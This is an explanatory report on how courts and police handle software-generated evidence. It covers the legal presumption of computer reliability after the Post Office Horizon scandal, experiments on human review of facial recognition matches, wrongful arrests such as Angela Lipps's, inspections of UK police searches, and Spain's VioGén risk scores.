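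It is disputed how much the legal presumption that computers work correctly contributed to the wrongful convictions in the Post Office Horizon scandal. GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* says its writer, who has followed the scandal closely, knows of no case involving a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court.

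Both points are fair, but they don't show that the presumption had no effect. A rule about who must prove what can shape a trial even if nobody mentions it, because prosecutors don't prepare evidence they don't expect anyone to demand. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would have had to present its error records or call a witness to say that they contained nothing of concern. A witness could still have lied, but the Post Office would have found it harder to avoid the subject altogether.

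Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon, is also still in dispute. It ran on separate computers, and Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that it depended on corrupted floppy disks and the program itself was wrong. The body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice has sent two convictions based on Capture to the Court of Appeal. As of June 2026, the Post Office was opposing the appeals. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, argued that prosecutors may have had other evidence and that it was unclear how far they had relied on the software. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders) reports that the head of the government's compensation advisory board called this argument neither balanced nor persuasive.

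### Proposals to change the presumption

The simplest reform would be to bring back section 69. EMM Legal's *Hard Cases Make Bad Laws* objects that a law written in 1984 could now apply to text messages, emails and social media posts as well as accounting systems. Prosecutors would have to prove that an enormous number of devices were working, which would make trials longer and more expensive.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) therefore asked whether the law should distinguish software-generated evidence from general digital material such as messages. The distinction is reasonable, but it would be hard to apply to some of the cases above. Phone records may look like simple call logs, but the Danish records had passed through a program that could delete some calls.

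Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, proposed a three-tier system and wanted to shift the burden to the prosecution. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) introduces an earlier, two-stage proposal. The party relying on a computer would first disclose basic documents, such as its list of known errors and its security audits. If these gave cause for concern, that party would then have to show that the problems had not affected the evidence. This would cost much less than proving every system reliable, because a well-run organisation should already have the documents. It would still miss faults that nobody had recorded, such as the speed camera fault before the driver on the M5 complained.

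Members of the House of Lords tried twice in early 2026 to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. The February amendment, printed in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have restored section 69. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible change, which would remove the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

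Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. These rules govern how criminal courts run cases, and a committee can amend them without a new Act. He also relayed her account that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of the systems that produce it, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating it. Arbuthnot pointed out that courts in these countries had kept running, though the comparison doesn't show how much the English courts would have to spend.

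According to Hansard, Lord Keen noted that the government's call for evidence had closed in April 2025, almost a year earlier. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, according to Hansard, but warned that everything would depend on the detail of the rules.

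The Bill became law without it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, cover matters from arrest warrants to the suspension of internet domain names but contain nothing about the reliability of computer evidence.

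## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The Home Office and police forces often defend facial recognition and plate readers by pointing out that a person checks the result. Psychologists have tested such checks mostly with photographs of faces, because they can be certain who each photograph shows.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose face recognition software returns 100 wrong faces in a month and a reviewer rejects 70% of them, leaving 30. A second, equally good reviewer would leave nine, and a third would leave about three. This calculation is right only if testers measured the 70% on faces like these, and if a wrong face that fools one reviewer is no more likely than the others to fool the next.

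A reviewer will probably reject a smaller share of wrong faces in practice than in a test that includes many ordinary strangers, because the software searches the whole gallery for people who resemble the person in the picture. Suppose she rejects 90% of ordinary strangers but only 50% of close lookalikes. In a test with equal numbers of each, she would reject 70%, leaving 30 of every 100 wrong faces. But if 90 of the 100 are close lookalikes, she rejects 45 of those and nine of the other ten, which leaves 46. A second reviewer with the same rejection rates would reduce those 46 to about 23. At the 70% test rate, two reviewers would leave only nine.

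People and algorithms judge the similarity of faces somewhat differently. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked 111 Londoners to rate the similarity of 160 pairs of faces. Their ratings had a correlation with an algorithm's scores of 0.54 for pairs showing the same man and 0.43 for pairs showing different men, though the second figure is unreliable because there were only 16 such pairs. A reviewer can therefore catch some errors that are obvious to a person, such as a match between a man and a woman.

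Reviewers also reject some correct matches, so police miss more wanted people. If the software finds 90% of wanted people and the reviewer accepts 80% of those matches, police find 72%.

### Lists of candidates

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a task the Australian Passport Office uses to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. An older Cognitec program, from the same product line as the one the Police National Database uses, searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to the applicant's. The researchers put an earlier photograph of the applicant into half the lists. In the main comparison, participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the applicant was not there.

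Seven specialist facial examiners gave the right answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 48.1% for ordinary passport officers and 47.6% for untrained people. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. The examiners missed the applicant about as often as the other groups did, but they wrongly picked someone else less often. Years of service made no difference to accuracy among the passport staff.

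Participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52.3%) than with white ones (48.1%), the reverse of what similar studies had found. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the researchers suggest that the software had fewer non-white faces to choose from and found less convincing lookalikes among them. This result fits the idea that larger galleries contain more convincing lookalikes.

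*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes a 2018 experiment by Heyer and colleagues, in which Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With longer lists, they picked more strangers and found the right person less often. The paper also describes a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues, who found that people did worse with lists from newer, more accurate algorithms, because the strangers on them were easier to confuse with the right person.

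A better algorithm can leave fewer errors even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If it cuts the number of wrong faces from 100 to ten, and the reviewer rejects only 40% of them instead of 70%, six wrong faces remain instead of 30. But this reduction depends on using a threshold, so that the software returns only faces that score above it. If the software always returns 50 faces, a better algorithm removes hardly any wrong faces from the list, and the reviewer has to judge 50 faces that are harder to assess.

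### Lookalikes in a police lineup

Once an operator has picked a candidate from the software's matches, investigators may show his photograph to a witness alongside photographs of people they know to be innocent. Police have wrongly arrested several Americans after a witness picked them from such a lineup. A witness may pick an innocent man simply because he resembles the culprit, which is also why the software chose him.

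The Notre Dame experiment in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* tested whether gallery size affects this risk. Each of 104 students viewed six lineups. Before each lineup, the student studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight more photographs into two piles, one of him and one of other people, until all were sorted correctly. This usually took one to five minutes. After a short break, the student saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man they had studied.

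Five of the six were fillers, men who moderately resembled him (the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-image gallery). The sixth was either the man himself or an innocent lookalike, the stranger whom a face recognition algorithm ranked first in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs.

| Sixth photograph | Picked the sixth photograph | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
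|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 images | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

Students picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as they picked lookalikes from the smaller ones, and chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. Correct rejections fell to 37.5% for the largest gallery. The paper also gives slightly lower rejection rates for the two smaller galleries, 58.65% and 56.25%. Excluding students who changed their minds during a lineup did not change the pattern.

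In the lineups from the smaller galleries, students picked each filler 6% or 7% of the time on average, so the lookalike hardly stood out. With the largest gallery, they picked each filler about 8% of the time and the lookalike 20%. Police know at once that a witness who picks a filler is wrong, but a witness who picks the lookalike seems to confirm their suspicion.

A witness's identification is weaker evidence when the gallery is larger. If a suspect has an even chance of being the culprit before the lineup, being picked by the witness raises that chance to 87% at the error rate for the smallest gallery, but only to 73% at the rate for the largest. Indiana now requires police to have other evidence before they put a suspect found by face recognition into a lineup.

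The results on confidence are less clear. Students who picked someone rated their certainty from 1 to 10, and the averages were 5.80, 5.44 and 6.18 as the gallery grew. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but did not differ significantly between the largest and the smallest. The ratings include students who picked a filler, so they do not show how sure people were about the lookalike. The paper's conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes is stronger than this evidence supports. Students were more confident, with an average of 7.46, when the lineup contained the real man.

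The experiment used only eight suspects, all of them Black men, and the lineups for the largest gallery used only six of them. One or two striking resemblances could explain much of the increase. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the photograph collection, so the galleries differed in more than size. If cleaning the release missed anyone listed under two identities, a "lookalike" could have been the suspect himself.

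The students also differed from witnesses because they had just spent minutes studying several photographs of the man, while a witness may have seen an offender for a few seconds. The algorithm's first choice also went straight into the lineup, without an examiner who might have rejected it. Police galleries can be far larger, with 49 million photographs in one Michigan search, so they are likely to contain closer lookalikes. But the error rate barely changed between 500 and 5,000 images, so the rate at 49 million can't be predicted from the three data points.

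### Decisions made with the machine's answer in view

Reviewers usually know what the machine concluded, because its alert prompted the review. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, measured how much this knowledge affects people's judgement. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, each labelled on screen as "same", "different" or "unresolved". In two of the experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The table shows how often students recognised that two photographs were of different people.

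| Instruction to students | Correct label | No verdict | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully, because some labels are wrong | 70% | 69% | 48% |

In the remaining experiment, students saw no wrong labels until the last third of the task, and early on they received feedback after each answer. Their accuracy on pairs of different people was then 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. This suggests that a good record makes a machine's occasional errors more persuasive. The size of the drop is uncertain, however, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people. The researchers also assigned the wrong labels without regard to how similar the faces looked, whereas a real algorithm's errors would tend to fall on pairs that people already find confusing.

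People are also influenced by other people's verdicts. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested 376 volunteers and found that labels swayed them whether the stated source was a computer or a human. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that participants were similarly influenced by the decision of a fictional "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants who were themselves good at recognising faces were no less influenced. A second officer who hears the first one's opinion is therefore not an independent check.

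Face recognition algorithms influence human reviewers more when conditions are difficult. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger influence when the people pictured wore masks, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found the same when reviewers had to hurry. Operators of live cameras often work under similar conditions, with imperfect pictures and only seconds to decide.

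Information about the suspect can influence reviewers more than a confidence score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 American adults a picture of a robber and three supposed matches, all presumably innocent. Faces randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 received average similarity ratings of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 out of 7. But participants were about equally likely to identify each candidate as the robber.

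In a similar task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as in prison at the time, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Of the participants who identified someone, 51.2% chose the man with the supposed record, and 26.2% chose the man who could not have done it because he was in prison. Some probably misread that detail, because most participants failed the attention check at the end. The two tasks also used candidates of different races, so the experiment can't establish that background information always influences people more than scores do.

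### Errors that reviewers rarely see

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when fewer than one in 100 did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner.

The effect also occurs with faces. According to Mueller and colleagues, an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but missed nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was mismatched. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals were no better than other people at matching faces to identity documents, and attributed the professionals' errors partly to poor awareness of how often they were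 wrong.

Police reviewers are likely to overlook different things in different tasks. In a list of 200 candidates, correct matches are rare, so the operator may miss the right person. With live cameras in London, false alerts are rare (about one alert in 170 in 2026), so the operator may accept one as correct. If the laboratory effect carries over to the street, more accurate software makes operators less likely to notice its remaining errors. It might still reduce the number of innocent people stopped, because a tenfold cut in false alerts outweighs even a doubling of the share that operators fail to catch.

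### People, algorithms and the two combined

People are bad at matching unfamiliar faces even when no machine has given them a wrong answer. *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* found average accuracy of 66% to 68%. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers who compared photographs with the person in front of them accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

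A 2026 article from the University of Reading argues that critics of face recognition should keep human error rates in mind, which it puts at up to 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests. It reports that leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of faces when false positives are held at 0.3%. The human and algorithm figures come from different photographs and tasks, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

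Mueller and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and an algorithm the same 160 pairs of clear photographs, including 16 pairs that showed different men. The algorithm got every pair right, while 30 people in a pilot test averaged 64%. In the main experiments, 110 Londoners judged whether each pair showed the same man, first alone and then with the algorithm's answer. They knew that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Seeing its answers improved their results, but nobody matched the algorithm because people kept overruling correct answers. Mueller and colleagues also describe five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people helped by an accurate algorithm did better on average than people alone but far worse than the algorithm alone.

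An ordinary reviewer who can overrule the software may therefore lower overall accuracy on good photographs. Review can still be useful, because wrongly accepting a match and wrongly rejecting one have different consequences. A reviewer who rejects many correct matches but also half of the wrong ones still keeps some innocent people from becoming suspects. Police have to decide how many leads they are willing to lose for that protection.

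Specialists do better than ordinary reviewers. On the passport candidate lists, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports 76% accuracy for super-recognisers, 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. When comparing two pictures, the groups scored 97%, 90% and 82%. The study included only seven super-recognisers, too few to show that they are better than examiners.

Combining human and algorithmic judgements can work very well if each is made separately. Fysh and Bindemann cite a study by O'Toole and colleagues in which this approach was nearly perfect. In a simple version, a person rates a pair of faces without seeing the algorithm's score, and a formula then adds the rating to the score. If the algorithm's score is only just high enough for a match and the person is fairly sure that the faces differ, the combined result is "different". A vague doubt cannot cancel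 a very high score, whereas it can when the reviewer has a veto. Combining the judgements helps little with pairs that confuse both the person and the algorithm, such as identical twins.

### Conditions under which review helps

A reviewer adds most by recording her decision before seeing the algorithm's score, its ranking or a colleague's opinion. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates. They cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top of the list, even though the researchers had randomised the order.

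Mueller and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the similarity score rather than only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch". People who saw only the verdict leaned towards "match" and became too confident about borderline pairs. Mueller and colleagues did not test whether showing either is better than hiding the result until the reviewer has decided, so their findings do not contradict the advice to hide it. Police could follow both recommendations by revealing the score after the reviewer's first decision and recording any change of mind.

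The best way for police to display the candidates is less clear. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing them one at a time, as in some eyewitness lineups, to discourage people from choosing whichever face is closest. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, compared display formats with 180 untrained people, using lists of 50 faces modelled on the Italian police system. When the right person was absent, participants picked fewer wrong faces if they saw several together in a grid than if they saw them singly or in fours. They had studied the target face for five seconds and then worked from memory, so the result may differ for an operator who keeps the picture on the screen throughout.

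The person comparing faces doesn't need to know about a candidate's criminal record. An investigator can check afterwards whether the candidate was in prison or in another city at the time of the crime, or is much taller than the offender. These checks use information that the software did not have, so they can rule out even a perfect lookalike.

Police can also choose better reviewers. Accuracy among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* argues for selecting people by testing them on this task. The ability to match faces unaided seems to help people use an algorithm well. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who did very well with the algorithm's help had usually been accurate without it, though all of them were novices.

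A force could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing known wrong matches into their normal work. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which may help them stay alert. With 100 such cases, the force could estimate a 70% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The test faces should be close lookalikes from the force's own gallery, because reviewers who easily reject ordinary strangers may still accept many of the lookalikes that the software returns.

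## Wrongful arrests and inspections of police practice

Wrong answers in the experiments had no consequences for the people photographed, but an innocent person can go to jail when police accept a wrong match in a real case. Court papers and news reports from a few such cases show where the checks failed.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, neighbouring cities in North Dakota. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a product that searches pictures collected from the internet. The software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

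According to the lawsuit Lipps later filed, West Fargo police decided not to seek charges because nothing else supported the facial recognition match (Attack of the Fanboy, *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, 2026). Fargo detective Lucas Heck received the same lead and obtained a nationwide arrest warrant. Armed officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children.

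Lipps says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and that nobody interviewed her. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that she was also held for unrelated probation violations during part of this time. Officers then took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest.

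The first mistake was about which pictures police had searched with. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the thief. A match with the photograph on a fake card can at best identify the person in that photograph, and the thief may have used someone else's picture. It is unclear whether the card showed Lipps, in which case the software was right, or a woman who looked like her.

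Detectives could have caught the mistake by comparing Lipps with the bank footage. Her lawsuit says she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. They could also have asked for the bank records before the arrest; her lawyer found them months later. A judge who approves a warrant relies on the officer's application, and the two sides disagree about what Heck wrote. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes the complaint's claim that no bank witness had identified Lipps and no record placed her in North Dakota.

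Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that, in their reply, the city and Heck deny that he relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification. They say that any fault lies with Lipps or with others outside the city's control. But the city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. The court has not yet decided the case. The city could win even if its detectives investigated badly, because official advice to treat a match as a lead does not by itself create a legal duty.

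### Right matches and repeated checks

In Jacksonville, police arrested a father after an impostor had used his photographs. The software correctly matched the photographs to him, but the police wrongly concluded that he was the offender. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped, since it would have found the same man. To avoid the arrest, investigators needed evidence of who had used the photographs, such as the device or account the impostor used.

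A witness can also make a weak match look stronger than it is. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A search of 49 million photographs, using a still from the shop's camera, had returned his expired driving licence as the ninth candidate. Detectives then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. (Detroit has since settled his lawsuit and agreed to new limits on such line-ups.)

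The contractor's choice supported the software's less than it seemed to, because she had relied on the same video. If the thief in the video looked like Williams, both were likely to make the same mistake. A witness who had met the thief would have added some new information, although the line-up experiments show that a close lookalike can fool such a witness too.

English police also arrested Alvi Choudhury after a retrospective search. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, says the police accused him of a burglary in a town he had never visited. Big Brother Watch says they held him for nine hours. The group also mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in London, whose wrongful arrest led to a court case.

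According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, an operator and then an investigating officer should check a match before an arrest like Choudhury's. Asking him where he was on the day of the burglary would have given them information that was not in the two photographs.

### A gun alert that reviewers had cancelled

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. A program that scans the school's camera footage for guns flagged his bag of crisps as a weapon. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and then searched him. They found no weapon.

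Staff in the school system's safety department had already looked at the image, seen no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. The supplier, Omnilert, accepted that the alert was false but said its process had worked as intended.

In the experiments described earlier, researchers counted an error as caught when the reviewer gave the right answer. Here the reviewers did so, and armed police still stopped the boy. Better training in recognising guns would not have prevented this. The school needed a way to ensure that everyone who saw the alert also saw the cancellation, and that police checked the alert's current status before setting off.

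### Inspecting retrospective searches in England and Wales

HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published a 58-page report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. The home secretary had commissioned it a year earlier. In March and April 2026, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces, including the Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police. They did not examine live facial recognition or the phone apps that officers use to identify people in front of them.

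HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* describes retrospective searches as valuable when police use them properly. For example, they reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. But the inspectors wanted police to do more to prevent wrongful arrests, and made 16 recommendations.

Police now request more than 300,000 searches a year. In the year to March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 requests, while several made fewer than a thousand, according to Biometric Update. The inspectorate had encouraged police to search more. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported in 2025 that police requested about 250,000 searches in 2024, more than ten times the 2019 total.

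Inspectors found that experienced investigators generally knew they needed to confirm a match through other inquiries. Less experienced ones often did not, and they were more likely to request searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report's finding that, in a small number of cases, relying too heavily on the technology "led to inappropriate investigative action". The coverage gives no figure for how many of those cases ended in an arrest.

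Police are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC gives figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council for what they actually did:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

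These add up to 43, the number of territorial police forces in England and Wales. So only 12 forces, or 28%, showed they had met the requirement. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done the audits and failed to report them properly, but an inspector could not tell from the paperwork whether they had.

Many forces also lacked enough information to judge whether searches helped their investigations. Big Brother Watch objects that people could become suspects without any record of why. Without that record, a suspect's lawyer may be unable to find out that the case began with a search, or how far down the list the client's photograph appeared.

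Police also kept some custody images available for searches after they should have deleted them. The people in those images can still appear as candidates, even if the algorithm works well and the operator uses it properly. Liberty says some forces have also searched with photofits, composite pictures made from a witness's description. A photofit may resemble many people and may not look much like the offender, so the closest face in the database is a particularly weak lead.

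The ICO, which regulates data protection, found similar weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that five forces the ICO audited complied less well with data protection rules on retrospective searches than on live recognition. Biometric Update reports that the ICO later audited the Metropolitan Police and made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent. Live recognition, the newer technology, has attracted more public criticism.

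### Whether bias led to wrongful arrests

The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias in the Police National Database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. DIGIT reports that in December 2025, police and crime commissioners had said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Few people could have found such evidence, because the National Physical Laboratory's results were not public until that month.

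An investigator could test whether the lower threshold contributed to a known wrongful arrest. She would need the image that police searched with, the threshold they used and the list of candidates. She could then repeat the search at the higher threshold that police adopted and then abandoned in 2024, after what *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes as lobbying by forces. If the innocent person's photograph no longer appeared on the list, the lower threshold had helped to cause the arrest.

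That would still not prove that bias was responsible, because a lower threshold also adds wrong candidates from groups that the algorithm handles well. To measure the effect of bias, the investigator would have to repeat the exercise for many wrongful arrests and compare the groups, accounting for whom police had searched for. This is impossible if police never recorded the search, or if they have deleted the image, as data protection rules may require.

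### What database users know about a match

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspectorate's report. About a third of respondents did not know that a facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on facial recognition in the past year.

The survey had 779 respondents, 13% of the roughly 6,000 people eligible. They chose to answer, and the other 87% may know more or less than they do, so the figure of one-third could be off by more than the three or four percentage points expected from a random sample. Depending on what the nonrespondents know, between 4% and 91% of all eligible users could be wrong or unsure. The true figure is probably much closer to a third than to either limit, but the survey can't show how close.

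Most guidance and training is for people who operate the database, so investigators who only receive the results may know less than the people in the survey. But a respondent who gives the wrong answer about legal evidence may still check an alibi before arresting anyone. Researchers need records of what officers do to find out how much officers depend on software.

### How often officers change a risk score

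Spain has such records for VioGén, a program its police have used in domestic violence cases since 2007. After a woman reports her partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire about the man's behaviour and her circumstances. The program then estimates the risk that he will attack her again. The original version assigned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, and the level determined how much protection police offered. Officers could raise the level if they thought the program had underestimated the danger.

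Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers left the score unchanged in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 outside audit by the Eticas Foundation and officials who spoke to The New York Times in 2024. Eticas took this to mean that a system designed to support officers was in practice making most of the decisions.

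High agreement alone does not prove that officers were deferring to the program, because they would also usually agree with it if it were usually right or if their answers to the questionnaire already reflected their judgement. But the agreement rate limits how many errors officers can have corrected. Suppose the program underestimated the risk in ten of every 100 cases. Officers changed about five of every 100 scores, so even if every change was right, they missed at least half of the underestimates. If they chose which scores to change without regard to the program's errors, they would have corrected only about one of the 20 underestimates in every 200 cases.

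The New York Times also reported on a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. Of these women, 55 had a score of negligible or low. The program had plainly failed to identify many women in great danger, but this does not make the scores worthless, because most women received low scores. If 85% of all the women assessed were in the two lowest levels, a woman with a higher score would still have been about four times as likely to be killed. (The comparison probably understates how well the program ranked the risk, since women with higher scores also got more protection.)

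In January 2025, Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which abolished the negligible level and made low the lowest score a woman can receive. This may reduce false reassurance, but officers who rarely questioned a score of negligible may not question a score of low either. The 95% figure applies to the old system, and researchers would have to measure the new one separately.

As with other crime predictions, officers have no facts to check a VioGén score against when they receive it. If they look, they may therefore find better grounds for rejecting a face match than for rejecting a risk score.

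### Why nobody can give a rate of wrongful arrests

In April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted Kimberlee Williams's case as the fourteenth publicly known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in the United States. That September, Attack of the Fanboy reported that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a US research group, put the number of known cases at 16 or more. The second count may be higher because of new cases, a broader definition or both.

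Even deciding whether a case belongs on the list can be difficult. In 2021, police in Minnesota arrested Kylese Perryman, then 19, over a carjacking and robberies, and held him for five days. His work time sheets and phone data supported his account that he had been elsewhere. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) describes conflicting accounts of how he became a suspect. In one, the county's analysts identified him with facial recognition. In another, their images were too poor for the software, and a detective identified him by comparing photographs. If the second account is right, Perryman was not identified by software, and his arrest does not belong on the list.

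Other cases never reach the public. Nate Freed-Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, says that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. Suspects who do not know about a search cannot identify it as the cause of their arrest. An innocent person who lives near the crime scene and was home alone may also be unable to prove their innocence. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent people with unusually good alibis, such as Lipps, who had bank records.

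To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many arrests followed a match. They could not use the number of searches instead, because many searches produce no useful candidate and others identify a missing person or a body. The table below shows how much the rate depends on these unknowns. It starts with 16 known wrongful arrests, and all the other figures are invented.

| Arrests that followed a match | Wrongful, if every error became known | Wrongful, if one error in ten became known |
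|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.032% | 0.32% |
| 500,000 | 0.0032% | 0.032% |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. Sixteen cases can't show which is closer to the truth, so they don't support a claim that wrongful arrests are common or a claim that they are extremely rare. They also don't show how much more often black people are wrongfully arrested. Most of the publicly known victims in the United States are black, which fits the laboratory findings on false positives, but police may also search for black suspects more often.

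Britain has the same problem, because neither police forces nor the government keeps full records of what follows a match. The existing audit requirement would not make up for the missing records, even if every force met it. If 30 of 300,000 searches a year led to a wrongful arrest, a random audit of 1% of searches would have only about a 26% chance of including any of those 30. Auditors would do better to start with arrests that followed a match and ended without a charge, then find out why police or prosecutors dropped each case.

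### Whether the failure lies in procedure

Police usually respond to these cases by saying officers failed to follow procedure. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the Police National Database for the police chiefs' council, told LBC that retrospective searches provide "investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must make further checks. On this view, the software suggests a name, as an anonymous caller might, and a wrongful arrest happens because an officer treats the suggestion as proof.

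The North Dakota case best supports this view. If Lipps's account is right, two police departments received the same match and only one sought a warrant, so the outcome depended on how each department used the match. The arrests in Jacksonville and Detroit also depended on poor inferences after the search. In the Baltimore County stop, a human review had already corrected the software's mistake.

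But every wrongful arrest that follows a wrong match involves a failed check, since a successful check would have prevented it. Finding such a failure each time does not show that the software's errors were unimportant. For a search that names the wrong person, the steps combine roughly as follows:

wrongful arrests = searches × share that put forward a wrong person × share of those leading to arrest without an effective check

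Suppose police make 10,000 searches, operators pass a wrong person to investigators in 5% of them, and investigators arrest 4% of these people without an effective check. That produces 20 wrongful arrests. Halving either percentage would prevent ten of them. Police could in principle prevent all 20 by checking properly, whatever the quality of the software. If they can't rely on every investigator to do so, better software and higher thresholds also protect people.

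In January 2025, The Washington Post reported on 23 American police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition searches, and found that 15 had arrested people whom the software had matched without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those arrests may have been of the right person, which is one reason the habit can persist. An officer who doesn't look for other evidence and then gets a confession has no reason to think anything went wrong.

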